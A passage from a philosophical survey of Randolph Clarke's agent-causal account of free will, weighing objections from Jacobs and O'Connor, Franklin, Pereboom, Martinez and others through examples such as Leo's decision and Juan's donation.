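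They themselves hold that things have causal powers because of their properties, and that laws describe these powers. On this view, a law that connects Leo to his reasons has to reflect something about his power or the power of his reasons. In a passage that Franklin quotes, Clarke did suppose that some property gives people the agent-causal power, and that "any agent who has that property when she acts agent-causes her action".

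We could develop this suggestion by comparing Leo and his reasons with water and salt. Water's power to dissolve salt and salt's power to dissolve in water always operate together, and this was not very mysterious even before chemists could explain it. Perhaps Leo's power is likewise by nature a power to cause decisions jointly with reasons.

The comparison with salt fails because Clarke thinks that reasons can sometimes cause an action without the agent also causing it. The man with an irresistible craving for morphine takes his dose because his craving and his beliefs cause him to, and he is not a further cause. Salt never dissolves without a solvent, but on Clarke's account reasons need the agent as a further cause only in people whose agent-causal capacity is operative. The capacity must therefore both add a cause and prevent Leo's reasons from causing his action on their own, the way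 the addict's reasons do. Clarke's laws do not explain how it prevents this.

The converse, that Leo never causes an action without a reason, needs less explanation. As Franklin notes, Clarke holds that an event is an action only if suitable mental states cause it, even when the agent causes it too. If Leo alone caused his arm to jerk, the jerk would not be an action on this view. So whenever he causes an action, mental states such as his reasons must be among its causes, and we need no law of nature to guarantee this. Clarke would still have to explain why Leo cannot use his power to produce mere jerks.

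A noncausal theorist such as Ginet would reply that reasons need not be causes. Clarke cannot drop reasons as causes, because he thinks that a desire with no effect on Leo would not explain what Leo did. He therefore needs both causes and something to coordinate them.

### Which cause leads

Jacobs and O'Connor next argue that one of the two causes must be "in the driver's seat". They think this follows from Clarke's claim that the agent and her reasons are not each partial causes.

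Two causes can produce an effect together without one working through the other. When two people push a stalled car, each supplies some of the force. When two bullets strike a man's heart at the same instant, either would have been enough to kill him. On Clarke's account, Leo and his reasons fit neither pattern, because they do not each supply part of the decision and neither could have produced it alone. This may suggest that one must work through the other, as a hand moves a stone by moving a staff.

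The image of a driver's seat does not refute Clarke, because two causes can depend on each other without either controlling the other. For example, lightning and dry brush can start a fire together when neither would have started it alone. Neither causes the other, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the fire.

The demand for an order of explanation is harder to meet. Jacobs and O'Connor want to say that the agent caused the action he did because he had certain reasons, and not the other way around. Clarke's laws do not provide this order, because they let us infer each cause from the other. If Leo caused his decision to tell the truth, then some reason for telling the truth caused it too, and vice versa.

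Explanation often runs in only one direction, even when inference runs in both. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. But only the height explains the shadow, because the pole blocks the light. We learn the direction from what causes what, not from the formula. Clarke did not say that Leo's reasons cause Leo's causing of the decision, or that Leo's causing it makes his reasons effective, so we cannot find the direction in the same way.

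Clarke can partly answer this by distinguishing Leo's having a reason from that reason's taking effect. Before he decided anything, Leo recognised that his friend trusts him, and he would have recognised it even if he had gone on to lie. But he could not have caused a decision to tell the truth unless he had some reason to tell it. So his causing the decision depends on his having a reason, but not the other way round.

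On the earlier figures, the probability that Leo would cause a decision to tell the truth was 0.7. His friend's trust accounted for 0.5 of this, and his fear of the repair shop for 0.2. If he had never noticed his friend's trust, and his fear had stayed just as strong, the probability would have been only 0.2. So it is natural to say that he was likely to cause this decision partly because he knew his friend trusted him.

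But his fear also made him more likely to cause the decision. Suppose he had both reasons and acted only on his friend's trust. We then want to say that he caused his decision because of the trust and not because of the fear. The two reasons differ in that his recognising the trust caused the decision and his fear did not. This difference is about which reason took effect, and the laws connect a reason's taking effect with Leo's causing the decision without making either prior to the other.

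Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it therefore causes trouble for Clarke when he has to explain why Leo *caused* the decision. Clarke can explain the decision itself by the reason on which Leo acted. To explain why Leo caused it, he can cite the reasons Leo had, but he cannot easily single out the one that moved Leo. O'Connor and Churchill try to supply this explanation by proposing that reasons change the strength of an agent's tendency to cause each intention.

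### Why the agent caused the action

Rebekah Rice's *Agent Causation and Acting for Reasons* (2011) examined the theory that an event is an action if and only if an agent causes it. Rice also raised an objection to Clarke, which Martinez adapted in *Rethinking Agent Causation* (2024) to the example of a woman named Isabel who raises her arm. We can explain why Isabel's arm went up by citing the reason that caused it to go up. But we can also ask why Isabel, as an agent, caused it to go up. Her reason did not cause her to do that, so it is unclear what the answer could be.

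Martinez is unsure how damaging this is, because explanations have to stop somewhere and we already have a reason for Isabel's action. The explanations given by Clarke's event-causal rivals also have to stop somewhere. If Elena takes the job in another city, they can say that her reasons for going caused her decision, but they cannot say why those reasons prevailed when her reasons for staying might have prevailed instead.

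Still, it matters where an explanation stops, because Leo's control over his decision is supposed to consist largely in his causing it. If no reason explains why he caused it, then he had a reason for his decision but none for exercising his control as he did. His exercise of control would always agree with one of his reasons, but we could not say he exercised it *for* that reason.

Clarke could reply that this treats Leo's causing his decision as a second action. On O'Connor's account, a decision is the agent's causing of an intention, so asking why the agent caused the intention is just asking for his reason for deciding. But Clarke thinks the decision is the event Leo causes. Leo performs one action, the decision, for which he has a reason, and his causing it is not a further action that needs its own reason.

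That reply is fair if we are asking for Leo's reason, but we can ask why something happened even when it is not an action. Clarke himself did so with the lightning and the brush fire, where he required that the dryness of the brush helped cause some part of what happened. Leo's reason meets this requirement, because it helped cause his decision, which corresponds to the fire.

Passing the test may not be enough. Suppose two flashes struck the brush at the same instant and both helped to start the fire. We would not say that one flash caused the fire because of the other. The dryness of the brush is different, since a flash can start a fire only where something is dry enough to burn. Leo's reasons are like the dryness, because under Clarke's laws he could not have caused a decision to tell the truth without a reason to tell it. So Clarke can partly answer Rice by saying that Leo caused the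 decision because he had a reason that allowed him to. But Leo's fear of the repair shop would have allowed him to as well, so this answer has the same gap as Clarke's answer about the order of explanation.

The reviewer's complaint that Clarke's agents act only "partly for reasons" raises a similar problem. The fact that Leo's reasons are not sufficient for his decision does not by itself justify the complaint. Reasons are never sufficient on their own. Leo also had to be awake to decide anything, and nobody concludes from this that people act only partly for reasons. But Leo's causing the decision, unlike his being awake, is meant to settle what he decides. If no reason explains his causing it, the complaint is justified.

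### Reasons as causes of the agent's causing

Clarke could supply the missing explanation directly if he let Leo's reason cause Leo's causing of the decision. The reason would then clearly come first, and it would be easy to say which of his reasons Leo had acted on. According to Martinez, an account on which reasons are prior causes also explains why an agent causes what she does.

Jacobs and O'Connor argue that Clarke cannot accept this help. If he did, causation by reasons would come before causation by the agent, and so would be more fundamental. In their view, such an account would be no better than a simple event-causal one that leaves the agent out.

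To judge whether Clarke's two causes fit together, we need to know whether anything could cause an agent's causing of something. O'Connor thought nothing could, because a cause produces a complex event by producing its first part, and the first part of this event is the agent, a person, who cannot be an effect.

Franklin replies that this argument rules out one familiar way of causing a complex event here, but does not show that there is no other way. People who believe in agent causation already think that agents cause things in a way that does not reduce to causation by events, so they should not be surprised if an agent's causing something is also caused in an unfamiliar way. O'Connor first concluded that it is strictly impossible for anything to cause an agent's causing of an event, but by 2009 he claimed only that it is not clear that anything could.

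Franklin adds an example that relies on a view of causation much like Jacobs and O'Connor's. When a man punches a window and it breaks, the breaking is the window's exercise of a power, its fragility. So the man has caused a substance to exercise one of its powers. If a punch can do this to a window, we need a special reason to think that a desire could not do it to a person.

This example makes it more plausible that a person's causing something can have a cause, though a defender of O'Connor could say that a window has no choice about when to exercise its fragility. Martinez is less convinced by the reply that there might be some unfamiliar way for an agent's causing to have a cause. He grants that nobody has shown this to be metaphysically impossible, but he thinks no existing theory of causation makes sense of it. He proposes that Isabel's exercising her power at a particular time is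 an event, and that this event is the first part of her causing her arm to go up. Since events can have causes, her reason can cause her to exercise her power.

This removes the difficulty, but it makes agent causation a kind of event causation. If the event of Isabel's exercising her power causes her arm to go up, then her causing it consists in one event's causing another. Most agent-causal theorists, including Clarke, have denied that agent causation works this way. Martinez accepts this consequence because he argues that a theory of free will loses nothing important if we translate agent causation into causation by events of this special kind. Anyone who disagrees with him would have to rely on Franklin's argument.

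Even if Leo's reasons can cause him to cause his decision, it does not follow that he adds nothing. A lit fuse sets off dynamite, but the dynamite still does the blasting. Velleman, in a passage that Franklin quotes, wrote that an agent's role is to "intervene between reasons and intention", and that reasons affect an intention by affecting the agent first. On Clarke's official account, Leo and his reasons both act directly on the decision. If the reasons caused him to cause it, he would stand between them and the decision, as Velleman thought an agent should.

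But Clarke added the agent to give Leo a further power to influence which of the open decisions he makes. Imagine again two worlds with the same history up to the moment of decision. In one, Leo's recognising his friend's trust causes him to cause a decision to tell the truth. In the other, his recognising what he would lose by telling the truth causes him to cause a decision to lie. What settles which of these reasons causes him to cause a decision? If Leo does, he needs a further exercise of his power, and the same question arises about that exercise. If nothing does, Leo is in the position that Clarke objected to, except that the open step comes slightly earlier.

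For a libertarian who shares Clarke's purpose, then, Jacobs and O'Connor are right that this change defeats the point of the account, but it need not trouble a compatibilist. Martinez concludes that compatibilists can accept reasons as prior causes, since they already allow that everything an agent does may have earlier causes, but that libertarians will like this even less than the view on which reasons and the agent are joint causes. Franklin avoids this difficulty because he thinks the case for agent causation has nothing to do with determinism. He also needed to show only that reasons could cause an agent's causing of something, not that they do. According to Martinez, Franklin has more recently endorsed a view like Clarke's, with the agent and her reasons as joint causes.

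### Juan's donation

All these objections concern how an agent's reasons explain what she causes. Martinez raises another problem, about whether the agent has any control over the reason for which she acts.

Juan is on a date with Isabel when they meet someone collecting money for UNICEF. Juan sees two reasons to give. A donation would relieve some suffering, and it would impress Isabel. He gives some money in order to relieve suffering. He seems to deserve praise for this, and more than if he had given to impress Isabel.

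If Juan and his reasons are joint causes, he and his desire to relieve suffering caused the donation together. But his desire to impress Isabel might have caused it instead. Suppose he also had a reason to keep his money, and the probabilities were as follows.

| What Juan causes | Reason that causes it with him | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| His giving money | To relieve suffering | 0.5 |
| His giving money | To impress Isabel | 0.3 |
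| His walking on | To keep his money | 0.2 |

Juan has some control over whether he gives, because he causes his giving and could have caused his walking on instead. But he makes the same contribution whether he gives from compassion or from vanity, and only the other cause, his reason, is different. Martinez argues that we become less inclined to praise Juan when we notice this, because he did not control which of his reasons took effect.

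Martinez tests a view on which an event is an action because the agent causes it, whereas Clarke uses agent causation only to explain freedom. This difference does not help Clarke, because Juan is a joint cause of the same donation on both views.

The case is awkward for Clarke because it revives a complaint against event-causal libertarians, that they cannot explain how an agent has a choice about which of her reasons takes effect. Clarke's account answers this complaint when the reasons favour different actions. Leo has a reason to tell the truth, because his friend trusts him, and a reason to lie, because of the cost of the camera. By causing one decision rather than the other, he also determines which side's reasons take effect. But when two reasons favour the same action, as they do for Juan, he does not choose between them by causing the action, so Clarke's account, like the event-causal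 view, does not explain how he has a choice about which one takes effect.

Perhaps nobody has the kind of control that Juan seems to lack. According to *Controlling our Reasons*, philosophers have mostly assumed that we do not control the reasons for which we act, because acting for a reason is not something that we do. Such control may also lead to a regress. If Juan chose to act out of compassion, we could ask what his reason was for choosing that, and whether he controlled that reason too. If nobody has such control, it is unfair to criticise Clarke for failing to provide it. We could praise Juan for giving freely, and separately admire him for being someone who can be moved by other people's suffering, as we admire people for a gentle temperament they did not choose.

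This division is plausible for many cases, but it does not fit Juan's very well. His character is the same whether compassion or vanity takes effect, since he had both desires at the same strengths all along. Yet we would think less of his donation if vanity had caused it. Either we are wrong to think so, or the credit he gets depends on something he did not control. Martinez thinks that compatibilists can accept this more easily than libertarians, who care a great deal about whether an action has its source in the agent. *Controlling our Reasons* argues, against the usual assumption, that we do control the reasons for which we act and believe. If that is true, a theory of free action should allow for that control.

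Clarke could allow for it by describing more exactly what Juan causes. Deciding to give in order to relieve suffering and deciding to give in order to impress Isabel might count as two different decisions. Under Clarke's laws, an agent causes an action only if a corresponding reason causes it too, and the reason for a decision to relieve suffering is presumably the desire to relieve it. So if Juan causes that decision, his compassion must also cause it. The first two rows of the table would then differ in what Juan causes, and he would have the same sort of control over his motive that Leo has over telling the truth.

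The revised version of Clarke's account has an advantage over O'Connor's account, which seemed to let a vain man adopt a good motive just by forming a high-minded intention. On the revised version, Juan's compassion must help cause his decision to give if he is to decide out of compassion. If it were too weak to have any chance of moving him, he could not decide for that reason, whatever he told himself.

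The revision would not cover every case. It adopts Ginet and O'Connor's idea that a decision includes the reason for which the agent makes it, so it also faces Mele's objection about decisions made for many reasons. Causing such a decision would not settle whether the reasons the agent leaves out of its content also take effect. If she is praiseworthy partly because of one of those reasons, she is in the same position as Juan before the revision.

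The revision also makes it more important to get the order of the two causes right. We would now want to say that Juan's compassion took effect because he decided to give out of compassion. But Jacobs and O'Connor want his reason to explain why he caused his decision. Both explanations can be true if *having* the desire to relieve suffering helps explain why Juan caused the decision, and his causing it explains why the desire *took effect*. Clarke would then have to explain how an agent makes one of his own reasons effective, which he can't do just by citing a law under which the agent and the reason always act together.

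## From 2000: whether causation by the agent adds control

Clarke made the agent a cause to give Leo a power over his decision that his reasons alone do not give him. Even if Leo and his recognition of his friend's trust jointly cause him to tell the truth, some critics doubt that he has any more control than he would if his reasons were the only causes.

### Replaying Leo's decision

Peter van Inwagen, Alfred Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji have argued that the luck objection, which event-causal libertarians have long faced, applies to agent-causal theories too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the objection with Leo as its example:

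1. Leo causes a decision to tell the truth. Until he does, there is a chance that he will instead, at that very moment, cause a decision to lie.
2. So there is a possible world exactly like ours up to that moment in which he causes a decision to lie.
3. Nothing before that moment, in Leo or anywhere else, accounts for the difference between his causing one decision and his causing the other.
4. So the difference is just a matter of luck, and Leo cannot be responsible for his decision.

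Agent-causal theorists appealed to Leo himself to explain which decision he makes. But Leo is present in both worlds, with the same character, reasons and power to cause decisions. Saying that he caused both decisions does not seem to help explain why he told the truth in one world and lied in the other.

In 1983 van Inwagen illustrated the problem by imagining the same moment happening again and again. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, quotes a version by Mark Balaguer. Someone is equally torn between two options and picks one. God then rolls the universe back and replays the decision. If God did this 100 times, we should expect her to pick each option about 50 times, and her choice would begin to look like a matter of chance.

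On the earlier figures, Leo would tell the truth in about 70 of 100 replays and lie in about 30. Every replay would start with the same broken camera and the same thoughts in his head. After watching 99 of them, we could forecast the overall proportion quite well, but we could not tell whether he would lie in the last one. His friend's trust might explain why he tells the truth so often, but it would not explain why he tells it in the hundredth replay, since he was just as aware of that trust in the replays in which he lied.

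Leo's replays would look like tosses of a biased coin whether he controlled each decision or nobody did, because we would see only a list of truths and lies in a steady proportion. The thought experiment makes it hard to ignore that nothing in Leo's past explains why he lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. To conclude that he lacks control, we still need the premise that a difference his past doesn't explain is a matter of luck.

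### Whether the difference is just luck

Clarke defended agent-causal theories against the luck objection in 2005, and the encyclopedia article he co-wrote gives a reply that defenders of these theories can make. If Leo exercises his free will in causing his decision, then the two worlds differ in how he exercises it, and the difference is not just a matter of luck.

Meghan Griffith also answered van Inwagen in 2005, and her "Why Agent-Caused Actions Are Not Lucky" (2010) defends the claim in its title. Pereboom refers to the later paper and gives a similar answer. He thinks an agent-causal libertarian should locate Leo's control in Leo's causing something, not in any earlier event. The luck objection holds fixed everything up to the moment of decision, but it leaves out the one thing that matters, which is how Leo uses his power. If we hold that fixed too, the outcome is the same every time.

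This can seem to assume what it should prove. The critic wants to know why Leo used his power to tell the truth when he might have used it to lie. Replying that he used it differently in the two worlds restates the difference that the critic considers a matter of luck. The critic has also been given no reason to accept that using this power amounts to exercising free will.

The encyclopedia article does offer a reason. Many people think that someone acts freely when several alternatives are open to her, she determines which one she pursues, and her action originates with her. The agent-causal theory seems to fit this description, since Leo could have done either thing, he caused what he did, and nothing caused *him*. But a critic can accept all of this except that Leo determined *which* decision he made. He caused the decision that occurred, and he would equally have caused the other one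 if it had occurred.

The critic's argument also assumes that control over a decision always depends on something that was already in place. Otherwise, the difference might not be just luck even if nothing *before* the decision accounts for it. Libertarians have no reason to grant this assumption, because they think that people exercise control when they decide. The agent-causal reply therefore shows that the objection does not refute the theory, but using the reply to prove that Leo has control would beg the question.

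However, event-causal libertarians can also use this as a defence. Balaguer answers the replay argument by saying that the same man does the choosing in every replay. Saying that Leo *makes* the decision in every replay seems to help about as much as saying that he *causes* it. An agent-causal theorist will object that on Balaguer's view the man's reasons do all the causing. That may be a good objection, but it is not about luck.

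Clarke later reached much the same view. In his 2019 paper, he supposes that Leo's power is as independent as anyone could want, so that Leo causes his decision as a substance and no law of nature governs how he does it. The two worlds still have the same past, and we can still ask whether the difference between them is luck. Clarke says that positing an agent cause does not answer this question, but he does not say that it has no answer.

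As Clarke explains, Mele uses the problem to demand an explanation, not to refute libertarianism. A libertarian must explain either why the difference is not just luck or how people can be responsible despite it. Mele offers the second kind of explanation. A small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance until he decided that he would snatch it. As he grows up, his decisions shape his character and so change the odds of his later decisions, and his responsibility grows with them. If this is right, the problem of luck is manageable, but Mele's explanation does not need an agent cause either.

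### Causes that Leo does not control

Some objections concern Clarke's account in particular. Agent-causal theorists have traditionally complained that on an event-causal view, Leo does not control the events that cause his decision. For example, he did not choose to notice that his friend trusts him. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Clarke's account gives Leo no more control over these events. It only makes them necessary for his decision, rather than sufficient as on the event-causal view. The reviewer argues that if Leo lacks control over a necessary and immediate cause of what he does, he lacks the control that free will requires, and that it does not help much that he is a necessary cause too.

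This requirement is too strict. Leo's decision also depends on his brain working properly, which he does not control, and nobody thinks he is unfree for that reason. Something we need but do not control limits our freedom if it takes options away from us. Leo's reasons give him options. He can tell the truth or lie because he sees a reason to do each.

Clarke can also reply that although Leo does not control whether he has noticed his friend's trust, noticing it cannot cause a decision unless Leo causes the decision too. This seems to give Leo a veto, which an event-causal libertarian cannot give him, because on that view Leo contributes nothing beyond what his reasons contribute.

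This is a strange veto, though, because Leo has no chance to consider whether to let his friend's trust take effect. A president reads a bill before deciding whether to veto it, but Leo and his reason always cause the decision together. We could just as well say that his reasons have a veto over him. Leo's contribution must therefore lie in the causing itself, not in a chance to approve or block what his reasons do.

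Haji's "Active Control, Agent-Causation and Free Action" (2004) makes it difficult to say what adding the agent as a cause achieves. As Pereboom reports the argument, Haji stresses that, given the same history, Leo might not have caused his decision. Libertarians who add an agent cause were dissatisfied with reasons that might or might not take effect, but the same is true of the cause they add. On the earlier figures, adding Leo as a cause leaves the probability that he will tell the truth at 0.7.

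Markus Schlosser's "Agent-causation and Agent Control" (2008) raises a more general doubt. Franklin cites it for the charge that the agent-causal theory is explanatorily empty. We can press this charge by granting that Leo causes his decision and asking why this should count as controlling it. Causing something is not generally a way of controlling it, since a falling branch can dent a car without controlling anything.

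Many agent-causal theorists now believe that every substance is a cause in the way that Leo is. They therefore cannot answer that a branch is only loosely a cause and that, strictly speaking, its movement causes the dent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, an electron might then cause things without being determined to, and nobody would call it free. The article suggests that the difference may be that Leo acts for a purpose.

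This natural suggestion favours Clarke's account over a pure agent-causal one, since Clarke holds that Leo's reasons help produce his action. But event-causal libertarians also say that Leo acts for reasons. If that is what separates him from the electron, we still do not know what he gains by being a cause himself. Clarke answered that Leo gains origination, because his decision starts with him. People who think that responsibility requires origination will find it valuable, even if it does not make Leo any better able to control whether he lies or tells the truth.

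### Choices that match the laws of physics

Pereboom has argued since 1995 that even if agent causation would give us free will, we have good reason to doubt that anyone has it. His argument starts from the idea that physical laws govern everything in the physical world, including our bodily movements. Martinez illustrates it with a student named Ellie. Suppose the laws imply that each time a teacher asks a question, Ellie's arm has a 0.7 probability of going up. Over ten questions, we should expect her arm to go up about seven times.

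Ten questions would not test this very well, because chance alone often produces a total of five or nine. But if we imagine that Ellie faces the question thousands of times, the laws become much more demanding:

| Number of questions | Expected number of times her arm goes up | Range that chance will produce about 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 to 9 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 670 to 730 |
| 100,000 | 70,000 | 69,700 to 70,300 |

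Now suppose that Ellie raises her arm freely, as an agent cause, and that the laws do not govern how she uses her power. She might then raise it 60% of the time, or 90%. There are two possibilities:

1. Her choices match the laws, and her arm goes up very nearly 70% of the time. The same is true of everyone else's free actions, whatever probabilities the laws assign to them. Since nothing makes the choices match, this would be a coincidence too wild to believe.
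2. Her choices do not match the laws. In that case people's brains or bodies should depart from the physical probabilities, and we have no evidence that they do.

Pereboom concludes that we should not believe in agent causes of this kind. His argument would also hold if the laws were deterministic, because it would then be an even greater coincidence for every free choice to match them. It does not count against the view that agents are causes but that earlier events determine what they cause, since the laws could then govern agents along with everything else.

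Clarke's integrated account avoids the coincidence because it includes agents in the laws. Jordan Baker defended this reply in 2017. Martinez accepts that it explains the match but compares it with a simpler explanation, in which known physical laws produce the same 70% without agents. Physicists have evidence for equations such as Schrödinger's, which describes how quantum systems change over time, and agents do not appear in it. If both explanations predict the same movements, the evidence supports the one that doesn't add agents to the laws.

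In 2018, Jason Runyan proposed a different explanation of the match. Suppose the probability that Ellie will raise her arm is 0.32 at first. What she does on the first five occasions may change her brain, so that the probability for the next five is 0.7. Her choices match the laws partly because those choices keep changing what the laws predict. But Martinez thinks that the known laws, without agents, still explain each of these short runs at least as well.

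In "Are We Free to Obey the Laws?" (2010), Clarke questioned the assumption that creates the problem. Pereboom assumes that an agent with free will must have a power that no law of nature governs, not even a probabilistic one. Clarke argued that nobody has given a good reason to accept this, and he repeated the claim in his 2019 paper.

Clarke seems to be right that a probabilistic law need not take a choice away from Ellie. If the law gives a probability of 0.7 that she will raise her arm, it still allows her to raise it or not on this occasion. Nor does it require her to compensate for her earlier choices. If she has raised her arm only 600 times in the first 999 questions, the probability that she will raise it next time is still 0.7, just as a fair coin is no more likely to land heads after ten tails in a row. The law constrains how often she raises her arm in the long run only because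 it gives each choice a certain probability.

But this reply leaves Leo open to the luck objection, which is most vivid for agents who obey probabilistic laws. If a law fixes the probability of each of his decisions, the replays will settle into a steady proportion, and he will look like the biased coin in van Inwagen's thought experiment. A libertarian could avoid that picture by saying that no law governs Leo, so that his decisions need not settle into any proportion. But then he faces the coincidence argument, which threatens only agents who do not obey probabilistic laws.

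Martinez defends agent causation without putting agents into the laws of physics. He first argues that Pereboom dismisses too quickly the second possibility, that people depart from the physical probabilities. We do not know what these probabilities are for human actions, so we cannot check whether people match them. A theory may also make predictions that no one has yet tested. Physicists accepted relativity years before they had confirmed many of its predictions.

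More fundamentally, Martinez doubts that we know that physical laws govern everything. He borrows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's example of a thousand-dollar bill carried by the wind across St Stephen's Square. Physicists cannot predict where it will land, because they have no way to write down the force of the wind on it. Chemistry does not simply reduce to physics either. To predict the structure of a molecule from Schrödinger's equation, chemists treat its nuclei as if they had fixed locations. They take these locations from older chemistry, and quantum mechanics does not supply them. Martinez concludes that we should suspend judgement about whether physics wholly governs what people do.

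These examples do not show that anything escapes the laws of physics. Even if the laws governed every molecule of air, we could not predict the banknote's path, because we could never measure them all, and Martinez grants that the limits may be in us rather than in the laws. But Pereboom needs the claim that physics governs human actions, which is a large extrapolation from the systems that physicists can model. If that claim is true, the coincidence argument gives agent-causal theorists a serious empirical problem, but the argument cannot show that there are no agent causes unless we have independent reason to believe the claim. Clarke can use this point too. His laws include a cause that physicists have not found, and this is less of an objection if physics may be incomplete about people.

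### Pereboom's disappearing agent

The arguments so far challenge agent-causal theories. Pereboom also gives defenders of these theories their best-known argument that an agent cause is needed. In his 2014 version, an agent's moral motives favour a decision, her prudential motives oppose it, and the two are equally strong.

1. On the event-causal libertarian view, the events that come before the decision make it only about 50% probable. So they do not settle whether it will occur.
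2. On that view, nothing except events is causally relevant to the decision.
3. So nothing settles whether the decision will occur.
4. So the agent does not settle it, and she lacks the control that moral responsibility requires.

Pereboom calls someone morally responsible if she deserves blame or praise just for what she did, knowing whether it was right or wrong, not because blaming or praising her will do some good. He calls his argument the disappearing agent argument because the agent seems to vanish just when we need her to settle something. The equal odds are only for clarity, and the argument would apply just as well to Leo's 0.7 and 0.3.

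An agent-causal theorist can reject the second step by adding Leo as a cause, but Pereboom would not be satisfied with how Clarke's account does this. Pereboom thinks an agent can settle her decisions only if the laws that govern her reasons do not also govern her use of her own power, but in Clarke's account, laws connect her reasons to her use of that power.

### Franklin's challenge to the libertarian's argument

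Libertarians usually present agent causation as something that only they need. They argue that people in a deterministic world lack the control required for free will, that removing determinism alone does not give them more control, and that making the agent a cause does. Franklin calls this the standard argument, and he took an earlier version of Pereboom's argument to make the same point.

Franklin objects that an agent could also be a cause in a deterministic world. In his example, Jones is choosing between Yale and Harvard. Agent-causal theorists such as Clarke and O'Connor allow that Jones's motives might make it 0.7 probable that he will cause a decision to go to Yale. If motives can do this, it is hard to see why they could not make it certain. Jones would then still cause his decision, but he could not have caused any other.

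Libertarians therefore make the wrong comparison when they compare an agent cause in an undetermined world with someone in a deterministic world whose decisions are caused only by events. They should compare her with Jones, who is also an agent cause, so that the only difference is that nothing determines what she does. If removing determinism cannot add control, she has no more control than Jones, and the standard argument fails. If it can, it may also do so for event-causal libertarians, who may then not need agent causation.

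Clarke had granted that determinism does not rule out agent causation, but he argued that only an undetermined agent truly originates her actions. Jones does not originate his choice, because events long before he was born made it inevitable. Franklin replies that this argument assumes the absence of determinism adds something important, which Clarke had denied when he criticised event-causal libertarians. This is a serious problem for Clarke, because he relied on that denial to show that anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility should want an agent cause.

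Pereboom, who had used the same claim, now says Franklin has persuaded him to give it up. He thinks removing determinism can give an agent more control if she already has the power to settle what she does. He still denies that it gives more control to an agent whose decisions are caused only by events. The case for agent causation would then rest on the disappearing agent argument alone.

Franklin thinks there is a better reason to believe in agent causes, one that has nothing to do with determinism. When Leo determines for himself what to do, he weighs his motives and decides on that basis. If his motives and other mental states do all of this, Leo does it only if he is identical to them. But he is a person, not a collection of mental states. So if Leo determines what he does, he must himself be a cause. Franklin calls this the "It Ain't Me" argument. If it is sound, compatibilists have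 as much reason to accept it as libertarians do. According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, Ned Markosian goes further and argues that agent causation gives compatibilists a powerful reply to the case for incompatibilism.

The weak point in Franklin's argument is the claim that Leo does what his mental states do only if he is identical to them. Leo digests his lunch because his stomach and intestines do, although he is not identical to them. Event-causal theorists can say that he makes up his mind in a similar way. Franklin recognises that many of them give a more sophisticated answer, on which some of Leo's attitudes represent him in a way that the rest do not. In Velleman's theory, for example, the desire to act in accordance with reasons has this role. Franklin thinks these theories face serious objections, but he does not claim to have refuted them.

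Pereboom's argument would put less pressure on compatibilists to accept agent causation than Franklin's does. Franklin objects that something other than Leo settles his decision, while Pereboom objects that nothing settles it. In a deterministic world, Leo's reasons would settle it. Pereboom thinks that a compatibilist who accepts only event causes has trouble only when the reasons are too evenly balanced to determine anything. Such a compatibilist can answer that these cases hardly ever arise, and that when they do, people have some mental equivalent of tossing a coin.

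### What it takes to settle a decision

In 2019, Clarke argued that the disappearing agent argument fails even against event-causal libertarians. Suppose that Leo decides at noon to tell the truth, and that nothing before noon settled whether he would. Once he decides, the matter is settled, and he is the one who made the decision. He did not need to do anything else to settle it. An event-causal libertarian can accept all of this, so she can agree that people settle their free decisions.

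Pereboom might reply that on the event-causal view, Leo's causing something is just certain events' causing it, so he cannot settle anything that those events leave unsettled. Clarke denies that this follows. Suppose that a decision is the causing of an intention, and that Leo's reasons cause it. His reasons do not settle whether he decides, since he could have had them without their causing the intention. But their causing the intention does settle whether he decides, because that causing is his decision. So Leo can settle something that his reasons do not, even if he adds nothing to what they cause.

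Pereboom answers that Clarke uses "settle" in a sense that has nothing to do with control. When a coin lands heads, its landing that way settles whether it lands heads, but the coin does not control how it lands. In Pereboom's sense, Leo settles which decision he makes only if he determines which one occurs and makes the difference as to which one occurs.

This definition fits what people usually want from free will better than Clarke's does, but it does not obviously favour agent causation. To illustrate how an agent can make a difference, Pereboom says that she settles whether an action occurs if certain of her reasons cause it and their absence would not have caused it. On the event-causal libertarian view, Leo meets this condition, taken literally, because recognising his friend's trust caused him to tell the truth, and failing to recognise it would not have.

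Pereboom presumably thinks that Leo's reasons make a difference but do not *determine* which decision occurs, since they might not have caused it. But Leo, as an agent cause, might not have caused the decision either. We need to know why an undetermined agent can determine what happens if an undetermined reason cannot. Clarke similarly warns Pereboom against defining "settle" so that only a fundamental agent cause could settle anything. An event-causal libertarian would then simply deny that free will requires settling.

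Pereboom does not claim that the disappearing agent argument refutes the view that Leo causes his decision as a substance, and that this causation is wholly constituted by causation by events but not reducible to it. On this view, Leo is not a further cause alongside his reasons. Someone could therefore accept the argument, agree that Leo must be a cause of his decision, and still reject the additional cause that Clarke's account requires.

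## Since 2003: whether an agent can be a cause in its own right

Clarke's integrated account fails if a person cannot be a cause in addition to the events in which she takes part. At the end of *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* (2003), Clarke gave three arguments that no substance can be such a cause. The arguments apply to wrecking balls and cupfuls of water as much as to people. Since then, a growing number of philosophers have argued that substances cause things throughout nature. If they are right, Leo can be a cause too, but this does not distinguish him from any other substance.

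### Clarke's three arguments

The timing argument develops Broad's objection that something without a date cannot determine when an event happens. Broad required only that the total cause of an event include another event. The integrated account meets that requirement, because Leo's recognising a reason is an event. Clarke considered a stricter requirement, that every cause of an event must occur at a time. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, substances fail this requirement because they are in time only through the events that involve them. Leo himself does not occur, though his birth, growing up and death all occur at certain times.

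A defender of agent causation could reply that Leo causes his decision at noon in virtue of having a certain property at noon. Clarke thought this reply comes "perilously close" to admitting that the cause is Leo's *having the property at noon*, which is an event. Calling that event the cause would at least explain more simply why the decision occurs when it does.

The probability argument concerns causes that might not have produced their effects. Suppose there was almost no chance that Leo would decide to own up today until a phone call from his friend raised it to 0.7. The call raised the chance by happening, and undetermined event causes generally influence the chances of their effects in this way, before the effects occur. Clarke argued that anything with a tendency to cause an event should be the sort of thing that can do the same. Leo is not an event, so he cannot change the chance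 by happening.

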